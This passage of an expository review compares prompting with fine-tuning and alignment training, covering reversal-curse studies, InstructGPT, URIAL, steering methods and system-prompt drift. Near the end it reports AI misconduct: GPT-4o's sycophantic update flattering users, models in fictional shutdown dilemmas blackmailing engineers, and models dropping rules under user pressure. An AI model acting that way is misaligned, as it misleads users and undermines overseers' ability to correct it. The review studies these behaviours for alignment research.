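The celebrity result is the most striking, but its near-zero score is well below the 25% expected from guessing. Lampinen and colleagues found that, whatever the question, the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come after a description in training, while the right answers had only come before one. The score therefore reflects a strong bias as well as missing knowledge. Correcting the bias might have raised the score to the level of guessing, but probably not much higher, because GPT-3's probabilities for the right names were no higher than for random ones.

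The hierarchy is closer to real knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took real categories and properties and replaced their names with invented words, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". Some questions reversed a fact from the articles (abmes include gruds). Others required a deduction, such as that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. On these questions, prompting clearly did better than fine-tuning. But fine-tuning alone did better than guessing even on reversals, perhaps because the model could infer the answers from other facts. For example, if a model has read that birds include eagles but not that eagles are birds, learning that eagles have wings could still help it classify them as birds.

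For some categories, the articles stated only which larger category each category belonged to, and the model had to infer all its properties from that. Putting the data in the prompt hardly helped with these. The inference needs only two steps, but the model has to find the right two statements among thousands, with no other facts about the category to help.

On the largest data sets, fine-tuning used all the documents, but the prompt held only a random eighth of them because the model got worse as the prompt grew longer. This may not have removed much information, since the articles repeated many facts. The result shows that a prompt can work better than fine-tuning even with less data, and that a model may be unable to use everything that fits in its context window.

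Invented words may also have made prompting less accurate. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy with the data in the prompt fell considerably. Model size matters too. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on some parts of the hierarchy, including the syllogisms.

They also tested whether the model could learn a procedure, transforming formulas by made-up rules that resemble taking a derivative, such as turning $b^x$ into $x^b$ and "sin" into "meep". Prompting did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but it improved little with more, while fine-tuning kept improving. Bornschein and colleagues found the same pattern on Big-Bench Hard. Both methods handled new combinations of the rules about as well as combinations they had seen, so this task did not reproduce the large gap found with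 reversed facts.

### Fine-tuning on inferences drawn in context

If a model can draw an inference from its prompt but not from its weights, a developer can have it draw the inference first and then train it on the result. Lampinen and colleagues added two kinds of model-written text to the training data. For the first, a language model rephrased and reversed each sentence in isolation. For the second, it read the whole data set and wrote out what followed from one document in light of the rest.

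Fine-tuning on the larger set brought accuracy on the celebrity reversals close to 100%, about level with prompting. On the nonsense data sets, it beat plain fine-tuning and, in many cases, prompting. It also worked with the smaller model.

This doesn't mean that fine-tuning taught the model to reverse facts, since the added data could state the reversed fact outright and the model only had to remember it. The inference took place in a prompt before training, and fine-tuning stored the result. The researchers also had to anticipate what kind of inference the test would need. Their instructions for rewriting a sentence included a worked reversal, in which "trillips are taller than zax" becomes "zax are shorter than trillips". Whether the model infers the reversed fact or remembers it may not matter much to a developer, though, since the fine-tuned model can answer without the whole data set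 in every prompt.

Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, got similar results with more natural text and different models. They wrote 75 short items of hypothetical news, with five questions on each. One item defines the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x + y) \cdot y$, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion weights usually answered well when the news was in the prompt, but poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. Two smaller models struggled either way.

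The best remedy tested was to have the model write questions about an item, answer them with the item in its prompt, and then train on the questions and answers without the item. With the larger models, this nearly matched prompting on mathematics and coding, but a gap remained on the other subjects, such as scientific discoveries and sports records.

Leaving the item out during training turned out to be essential. With the news placed before each question and answer, the models learned almost nothing that they could use later without it. The training penalty suggests why. For the right token, with score $u$ and probability $p$, the penalty changes with the score at a rate of

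$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial u} = p - 1.$$

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 5% without the news, the rate is −0.95, and training raises the score strongly. If the news in the prompt has already raised the probability to 99%, the rate is −0.01, and the effect on the score is 95 times weaker. Fine-tuning on a document that defines a term and then uses it may therefore teach the term poorly. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues found that when a document restated a fact several times, training on each sentence separately worked better than training on the whole document.

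Another remedy is to change what the model has to predict. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 on sentences that were each preceded by a copy with some words hidden. The model therefore sometimes had to work out the name from the description. Accuracy on reversed celebrity facts rose from about 0% to 45.0%. Accuracy on nonsense comparisons reached only 16.7%, and it stayed at 0% if the name was never among the hidden words.

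They then compared the network's internal states for a fact and its reverse, and found them no more closely related than the states for unrelated facts. The model seems to have stored each fact twice, once for each direction, instead of learning that one implies the other. The analysis tested only for simple linear relationships, so it could have missed a more complicated link.

A developer can also keep the training documents and put the relevant ones back in the prompt when a question arrives. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) found in *Latent learning* that this helped with reversals and several other failures. They used an idealized search that always retrieved the right documents, which a real system could not count on.

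### Artificial languages

The advantage of prompting did not carry over to a task with no facts in it. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) had 18 open base models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, learn languages made of meaningless strings, each defined by a set of rules. In one language, the block A10 can be 3 1 or 1 2 3, A11 can be 6 5 or 6 4 5, and A12 can be 9 8 7 or 8 7. Larger blocks combine these, so A11, A10 and A12 in a row might give 6 5 3 1 8 7. Several more layers of rules build a full string of about 50 tokens.

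Ghosh and colleagues gave each model between 1 and 1,024 valid strings without instructions, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning ran for up to 50 passes over the data, and prompts repeated the strings up to 16 times. For each method, they kept the number of passes or repetitions that worked best.

They did not simply compare how probable each method made new strings. A fine-tuned model sees a test string on its own, while a prompted one sees it after many others, and this alone can change the probabilities. Instead, they tested whether a model could tell valid strings from invalid ones that differed by a single token. If $\ell(s)$ is the average penalty per token on a string, their measure is

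$$\text{AUC} = P\big(\ell(s_{\text{valid}}) < \ell(s_{\text{invalid}})\big),$$

the chance that a random valid string gets a lower penalty than a random invalid one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. Prompted scores varied much more. With up to 32 strings, which fit in every model's context window, the average for a model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B scored nearly as well with prompting as with fine-tuning, but most models did better with fine-tuning, and the gap grew with the number of strings. Longer context windows did not solve this, because Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B stopped improving well before their windows were full and then got worse.

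Prompting also depended more than fine-tuning on which tokens made up the language. Ghosh and colleagues kept the rules and replaced the digits with letters or with tokens that hardly ever occur in training text. Prompting did worst with the rare tokens, which affected fine-tuning much less. Fine-tuning can adjust the weights to use such tokens, which a frozen model never learned to make much use of. This fits the drop that Lampinen and colleagues saw when they gave celebrities nonsense names.

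The researchers then changed one to five of the rules and tested the models on the altered languages without further training. Prompting and fine-tuning now did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language with only one changed rule.

Fine-tuning used one learning rate per model family and might have done even better with an extensive search for the best rate. The prompts never explained the rules, so the scores measure how well models infer a grammar from examples, not how well they could follow it with the best possible prompt.

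### When each route generalises better

Lampinen and colleagues found prompting better on unfamiliar questions and Ghosh and colleagues found no difference, but their questions were unfamiliar in different ways. "Daphne Barrington is the director" logically implies who the director is, so the answer to a reversed question is present in the data. The strings of a language, however, don't imply that its rules will change. The nearest altered language allows 1 3 2 where the original has 1 2 3, and a model that had learned the original perfectly ought to treat that as an error, so a poor score on the altered languages is not a failure to draw an inference.

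Prompting has an advantage over fine-tuning when a question requires a model to combine or reverse facts it has been given, because the model can refer back to those facts while processing the question. Fine-tuning has to store the facts before any question is asked, in a form suited to how the training text used them. Fine-tuning has its greatest advantage when the test resembles the training data and there are many examples of one pattern, since each pass over the data makes the same computation a little more accurate. It also has an advantage when the tokens are unfamiliar or the model is small.

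This doesn't explain the results on MNLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better there, even on kinds of text that were missing from the examples. Mosbach and colleagues had also found fine-tuning as good or better on unfamiliar questions. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that some models had trained on MNLI, and note that its kinds of text may not differ much for this purpose. Both explanations are plausible, so it is hard to know how far the result from artificial languages applies to natural ones.

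### Fine-tuning that teaches a model to use its prompt

Fine-tuning can also change what a prompt can bring out. Given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," a model should answer "Greece". It has to infer from the examples that the question is about countries and then recall the Parthenon's location from its weights. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, studied how a model learns to do this. They trained a tiny two-layer network from scratch on 256 invented subjects, each with eight attributes, such as a country or a date. In the training text, filler tokens between subject and attribute indicated which kind of attribute would follow, much as "is located in" does in English.

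The network learned the facts and could complete sentences like those in training, but its accuracy on bare lists of pairs was near zero. Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned it on such lists using half of the subjects, and it could then answer about the other half too. Fine-tuning also worked when each pair in the lists still had one to five filler tokens, although the test lists had none. Since the second half of the subjects did not serve as fine-tuning questions, the network must have kept those facts from its original training and learned a new way to retrieve them.

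The researchers worked out how this could happen in an even simpler one-layer network. One part of it finds the subject and rules out every attribute that belongs only to other subjects. Another part identifies the kind of attribute wanted and supports every attribute of that kind. The score of a candidate $u$ is then

$$\text{score}(u) = [u \text{ is of the right kind}] + [u \text{ belongs to the subject}] - 1,$$

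where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. "Greece" scores 1, because it is a country and belongs to the Parthenon. "Italy" and the Parthenon's date each score 0, and the Colosseum's date scores −1. Before fine-tuning, the network can identify the right kind of attribute only from the words between subject and attribute. Fine-tuning lets it use the earlier answers in the list instead, and the stored link between subjects and their attributes doesn't have to change. Vasudeva and colleagues proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, one or two training steps on each part are enough. One assumption is that the fine-tuning data includes every possible attribute value, and in their experiments accuracy did fall when some were missing.

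The frozen model had the knowledge for the task but failed with a prompt that worked after a little training. This doesn't show that pretraining in general is insufficient. What a prompt can bring out depends on how varied the training text was, and this tiny network had only seen text about one subject at a time, while web pages are full of lists and tables. GPT-3, a base model, could use examples in its prompt to answer factual questions without such fine-tuning.

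### Large models and natural documents

Real and invented facts differ in how often and in how many ways they appear in text. A well-known fact usually occurs in both orders somewhere on the web, so a model can answer questions in either direction without reversing anything. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that most facts are rare, so the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. To counter it, they trained models on every text a second time with the word order reversed but names left intact.

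Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 for the reversal curse with questions about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent correctly in 79% of cases, but when asked for the parent's child in those same pairs, it named the celebrity in only 33%. They treat this result as tentative because they could not see GPT-4's training data. Using only pairs for which GPT-4 had named the parent correctly also guaranteed a high score in that direction. Still, the base versions of Llama showed the same imbalance, so training to protect people's privacy can't be the whole explanation.

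Short invented facts may also make learning from a prompt look easier than it is, because real documents can be long and may require a reader to apply many new rules at once. Strong recent models do badly on CL-bench, which tests learning from material in the prompt. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports scores of 27.0% for Kimi-K3 and 23.9% for the largest Qwen3.8 model. These models can reverse a fact stated in their prompt, so near-perfect scores on celebrity facts are a poor guide to how well a frozen model will learn from a manual.

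The same paper reports that training can improve this ability. The researchers altered public documents so that a model could not rely on what it already knew, then fine-tuned a weaker model on other models' answers to questions about the altered text. The weaker model's CL-bench score rose from 13.7% to 22.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 24.6%. With reinforcement learning but without the fine-tuning, the score reached only 16.9%.

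## Evidence on behaviour, from human ratings to deployed assistants

Benchmarks mostly measure whether a model's answers are correct. A useful assistant must also follow instructions, avoid making things up, keep a suitable tone and refuse to help with harm. These behaviours seldom have an answer key, so researchers ask people, or another language model, to rate the output. Ratings let researchers compare how well prompting and training work on open-ended requests, but they reflect the raters' tastes, and a rater may prefer a polished answer to a better one.

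### InstructGPT and a prompted GPT-3

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied examples and judgments, mostly for requests that customers had sent to OpenAI. Training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good responses, and GPT-3 trained on a set of about 13,000 prompts with these responses.
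2. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt in a second set of 33,000. A separate model, called a reward model, learned from the rankings to score any response.
3. GPT-3 responded to 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring responses more probable.

Let $r(x, y)$ be the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. If a contractor preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the penalty in the second stage is

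$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that the contractor prefers the first response. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The third stage also penalized GPT-3 for moving far from its behaviour after the first stage, because a model trained too hard to raise these scores can produce responses that score well but that people dislike.

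Contractors then compared the models' responses to requests from new customers. The table shows how often they preferred the full-size InstructGPT to other versions of GPT-3 with 175 billion weights.

| InstructGPT compared with | Preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot instruction prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of public language tasks | 78% |
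| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the tasks used for T0 | 79% |

Human raters preferred even an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the full-size GPT-3, whether or not GPT-3 was given the few-shot prompt. Training the full-size InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used in GPT-3's original training.

Much less work went into the few-shot prompt than into the training. Two of the researchers each spent an hour trying prompts on GPT-3 and chose their best two, and the team used whichever of the four the reward model scored highest. The 71% figure is therefore good evidence that this training beats a decent handwritten prompt, but weaker evidence that it beats the best possible prompt, since later automated searches often improved on handwritten ones.

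The two versions of GPT-3 trained on public tasks each used about a million examples, yet people rated them only about as highly as GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt. Evidently, changing the weights was not enough, and the training also had to resemble what customers wanted. Only about 18% of customers' requests were for classification and question answering, while about 57% were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

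Most of the test requests came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results were similar, though this test left out the few-shot prompt. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of particular raters.

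On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT added unsupported information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. In these toxicity tests, the training mostly made the model more responsive to its prompt. A frozen InstructGPT is therefore easier to steer than a frozen GPT-3, but only because its weights had already been changed.

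### A prompt made of fourteen conversations

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) tested whether a prompt could get similar behaviour from base models. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, totalling 4,600 words, between a person and an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. The team put these before each new conversation and tested models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. The prompt was too long for GPT-3's context window, but these models had a context window of 8,192 tokens.

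The prompt helped larger models more. The researchers had written about 200 pairs of responses to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. With the prompt, models chose the better response more often, and their performance rose faster with model size. Larger models wrote more toxic text when they weren't given the prompt. The prompt reduced toxicity, and the reduction grew with model size when the text to be continued was toxic.

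None of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the prompt also improved the scores for harmlessness. The models probably inferred the assistant's character and continued in it, which is closer to task recognition than to learning a rule from examples. Raters seemed to like the models less when the prompt contained only one conversation.

The prompt made small models worse at writing computer programs but made the models with 13 and 52 billion weights slightly better. Askell and colleagues suggest that the long, irrelevant conversations in the prompt confused the small models.

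They did not expect prompting to be enough. A base model imitates the text it has seen, so a prompt that describes an honest assistant may produce an imitation of honesty. For example, the model may imply that it can book a flight, because a human assistant could. An honest answer requires information about the model's own abilities, which text written before the model existed can't supply. A prompt could state some of these facts, but its author would have to know them and think to include them.

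#### Context distillation

To avoid the running cost of a long prompt, Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation, which trains a model to act as if the prompt were present. If $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the copy in training, the aim is to minimize

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big).$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far the copy's probabilities for a text $X$ are from the original model's, and it is zero when the two are equal. The original reads $C$ before $X$, but the copy reads only $X$. The texts can come from any large collection, such as the original training data, so nobody has to write new examples.

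Context distillation differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. Suppose the prompt is the list of numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt gives a high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list gives a higher probability to such lists, but not to 64 as the start of a new text. In the same way, fine-tuning on the 14 conversations makes a model more likely to write conversations like them, while context distillation makes it respond as though they were in its prompt.

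The distilled models were about as toxic as the prompted ones, but raters preferred the prompted models in about 53% of comparisons. The researchers call this weak evidence that distillation loses something. Because a distilled model is fine-tuned to copy behaviour that a prompt produced, finding a behaviour in a fine-tuned model does not show that the behaviour required fine-tuning.

### How much of the assistant is in the base model

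Some researchers go further and argue that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from predicting text. Under this "superficial alignment hypothesis", alignment training, which turns a base model into a helpful and harmless assistant, mostly teaches it a style. The name comes from LIMA, a 2023 study in which training on 1,000 examples was enough to turn a 65-billion-weight model into a fairly good assistant.

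Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing an aligned model, Llama 2 7B Chat, with its base version. They had the aligned model answer 1,000 requests. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the aligned model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens on which the models differed most often related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". Differences were largest near the start of an answer.

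This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the base model was continuing the aligned model's own words, and a good opening steers what follows just as a prompt does. If the base model independently agreed with each token 77.7% of the time, it would reproduce a ten-token opening only about 8% of the time. A few tokens can also greatly change behaviour. For example, whether a reply starts with "Sorry" or "Sure" may determine whether the model helps with a crime.

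Lin and colleagues directly tested whether a prompt can replace the training. Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, contains general rules for an assistant and three sample answers, each with a friendly opening, a detailed list and a short conclusion. In one sample, the assistant is asked about torturing a friend who stole money, and it refuses, explains why and suggests alternatives. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the models' output from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the averages.

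| Base model | Simple prompt | URIAL | Developer's aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | Not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With two of the three base models, the URIAL prompt did better than the developer's training. It raised the safety score of Llama 2 7B from 1.57 to 4.29, and a version with eight samples raised it to 4.97. But the sample answers imitate ChatGPT's style, and the raters were ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the ratings may have favoured URIAL for its style. Lin and colleagues do not recommend URIAL as a general replacement for training, which they think may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

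### Newer models and second questions

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models using MT-Bench. In this test, a model answers a request and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10.

| Model | URIAL, first answer | URIAL, second answer | Aligned version, first | Aligned version, second |
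|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 5.31 | 8.27 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

On the first answer, URIAL still beat the aligned versions of Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, two of the models Lin and colleagues had used. With the newer Llama models and GPT-4, it scored clearly below the aligned versions. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, the URIAL score hardly changed, while the aligned score rose by about 1.6 points. Developers' alignment training had apparently improved beyond what the prompt could match.

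URIAL did much worse on follow-up questions, partly because each example in its prompt contains only one question and answer. Extending the examples to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, and adding three more two-turn examples under a separate heading raised it to 6.71. The frozen model could therefore do better than the original prompt had shown, but the aligned version still scored a point higher.

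Part of URIAL's apparent success came from how the program chose tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that when the program always picked the most probable token and discouraged repetition, a newer Mistral 7B base model scored 6.52 on the first answer with no examples in its prompt, compared with 6.99 with URIAL. When tokens were chosen more randomly, the unprompted base model did much worse. The aligned model did well under all the settings they tried, so training had made good answers more reliable.

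Scores on the first answer stopped improving at 10 to 30 samples, and scores on the second got worse as single-turn samples accumulated. Selecting samples carefully worked better. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth sample and kept the best, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.61. Two more samples chosen this way raised it to 7.81, still below the aligned version's 8.27. These gains are somewhat optimistic because the search used MT-Bench itself, and they were less consistent on another test.

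The content of the examples in the prompt also mattered more than in classification, where Min and colleagues had found that random labels did little harm. When Zhao and colleagues paired each of the six example answers with the next question, Llama 3.1 8B's first score fell from 7.81 to 2.13. The model may have learned from the prompt that answers need not fit their questions.

Developers' aligned models were trained on far more data than the prompted models were given. With equal data, prompting and fine-tuning were much closer on the first answer. For Mistral 7B, they did about equally well with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was ahead with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompted score. Fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-up questions, even though both methods used single-turn examples.

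These results support the claim that base models can already produce much of an assistant's behaviour, and that a short prompt can bring it out in a first answer. This is weaker than the claim that alignment training only teaches style. Nobody has shown that a prompt can bring out all of an assistant's behaviour, especially in a conversation.

### Prompting compared with editing a model's internal states

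Another way to steer a model is to edit the vectors it computes as it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such edits with prompting and fine-tuning. The study tried to make two instruction-trained models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, incorporate each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary requests.

One simple edit uses the difference between averages. The researchers collected the model's internal vectors $h$ at one layer for texts with the concept and texts without it, and computed

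$$w = \text{mean}(h_{\text{with}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{without}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha w.$$

Replacing $h$ with $h'$ during generation pushes the output towards the concept, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Another edit uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks $h$ down into thousands of features, each meant to represent one concept. The experimenter picks a feature and increases it.

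A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for how well it followed the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/a + 1/b + 1/c},$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. An answer that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore gets no credit. The table averages the scores over the two layers tested in each model.

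| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to internal vectors) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a simpler trained edit) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Prompting tied for first place on the smaller model and won easily on the larger one, even though the researchers gave it one attempt and chose the best strength for most of the edits separately for each concept. Another model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the prompts. Fine-tuning used only 72 examples containing each concept, so more data might have improved its score.

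Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the original AxBench test underrated sparse autoencoders. They matched features to concepts using labelled posts from online forums and chose a strength for each feature. Their scores were close to LoRA's but still below prompting's. They also note that comparing other methods with prompting can seem unfair, because Gemma's developers had trained it to follow instructions. AxBench is strong evidence that a prompt can steer such a model towards a topic, but a topic is easy to state in words, and the test does not cover honesty or resistance to misuse.

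### System prompts in long conversations

A developer's system prompt has to keep working after many exchanges. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots with system prompts talk to each other. Llama 2 70B Chat and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. The researchers' analysis suggests that this happens partly because the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows, much as a long input weakens a trained prefix.

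Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, studied much longer conversations. They had seven models play eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, and generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue at ten points, including the start, and added the same test questions at each, so that only the preceding conversation differed.

As the dialogues went on, the models stayed in character less well and moved back towards the behaviour they had learned in training. Their personality scores became closer to those of the same models with no assigned character. The effect was stronger when users asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when they interviewed the character. The dialogues all fit within the context windows, so the models still had access to their instructions. Models playing a character were at first more likely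 to comply with harmful requests than models without one, but they refused more often as the role faded.

Conversations of this length are very rare in practice, and some newer models do well in shorter ones. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tested whether models followed standing rules over 12 turns. DeepSeek-v4-Flash followed them in 100% of checks, GPT-5.4 in 94.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90.4%. The scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each fell by only 4 points between the third turn and the twelfth.

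A model can also break a rule that it can still restate. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), models developed ideas under a set of constraints while the user pressured them. Gemini Flash-Lite could restate the constraints after every turn, but it failed to follow them adequately in 42.1% of conversations after the first turn, 78.9% after the second and 86.8% after the fifth. GPT-5.4's failure rate never exceeded 21.1%. Gradually fading attention does not explain Flash-Lite's sudden rise well, and a model that follows the user's latest request over earlier constraints may need a different remedy from one that can no longer recall its instructions.

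Repeating the instructions can reduce drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports that drift levelled off in its experiments and that reminders of the goal lowered the level. Fine-tuning can also help. *Point of Order* (2025) found that training models on their roles in simulated public meetings cut an average measure of drift from 0.128 to 0.080, although only 12 of 18 comparisons improved. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), Mu, Lu and colleagues trained models on realistic system prompts and conflicting user requests. The models then followed their system prompts considerably better, but the researchers still judged the available methods inadequate.

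Behaviour that comes from training can also drift. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal states of three models and found that they stayed close to those typical of the trained assistant during conversations about coding and writing. In conversations about a user's emotional problems or the nature of AI, the states moved far away, although nobody was deliberately trying to cause this. These measurements alone do not show how much the models' behaviour changed.

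### GPT-4o and Grok

Two incidents in 2025 show companies changing the behaviour of assistants already in use. In late April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it changed the system prompt on the Sunday after the release and that this quickly reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

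OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to training had together caused the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests and trials with users had looked good, though some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

The incident is weak evidence about the limits of prompting. OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before and after it changed the system prompt, and it had only a day or so to work on the wording. It also had the previous model ready, and going back to that familiar model was safer even if a better prompt could have solved the problem.

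*Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a more controlled study, also found partial success. It searched for odd habits that models had picked up from their training data, then repeated the search on Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts in place. The prompts greatly reduced the rate of failures but did not eliminate them. The results don't show whether the specific instructions caused the reduction or whether any long context would have had a similar effect.

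A prompt caused the other incident. On May 14, 2025, the Grok chatbot on the social network X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Its developer, xAI, said on X the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts.

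If xAI's account is right, a small edit to the prompt changed how a widely used assistant behaved within hours, with no new training. The steering was crude, since the instruction also affected replies on other subjects. But the public cannot check whether anything else changed at the same time, and xAI did not say what share of replies was affected. Incidents like these become public because something went wrong, so they can show that a prompt or an update may have a large effect, but not how often it does.

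### How far alignment training carries over

Training is useful for steering conduct only if it also affects behaviour in situations the training data did not cover. InstructGPT showed early signs of this. Over 96% of its training data was in English, yet it could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code more readily than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues offered these as examples and did not measure how often the model succeeded. In another example, it accepted a false premise and discussed why it might be important to eat socks after meditating.

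*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested models in situations more distant from their training. Earlier Anthropic research had put models in fictional dilemmas where some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misconduct on this test to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from acting under threat. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why.

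Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test was less useful because it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. A developer who looked only at the test might have thought the problem was solved. Any comparison between prompting and training that measures conduct in only one kind of situation could mislead in the same way.

The reasons a model learns for its behaviour may affect how its training generalizes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed.

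OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a clear failure with a method similar to that of Li, Wichers and colleagues. Training on documents about misbehaving AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained further to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and agents, it made no substantial difference whether the documents described good or bad behaviour. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some kinds of training can carry over widely but did not show that training usually does. OpenAI calls its results early and thinks other versions of the method might generalize better.

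## Proofs about what a prompt can make a fixed model do

When a prompt fails in an experiment, a different one might have worked. A proof can rule out every prompt at once, or guarantee that a good one exists. But researchers can only prove this for simplified models, so each theorem applies to GPT-3 only as far as GPT-3 meets the theorem's assumptions.

### Prompting as Bayesian inference

One influential account treats a prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, suppose that every document in the training text has a hidden "concept", such as a short biography's usual order of name, nationality and occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. If $\tau$ stands for a concept, or more generally a task, the best possible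 prediction is

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_\tau p(y \mid \text{prompt}, \tau)\, p(\tau \mid \text{prompt}).$$

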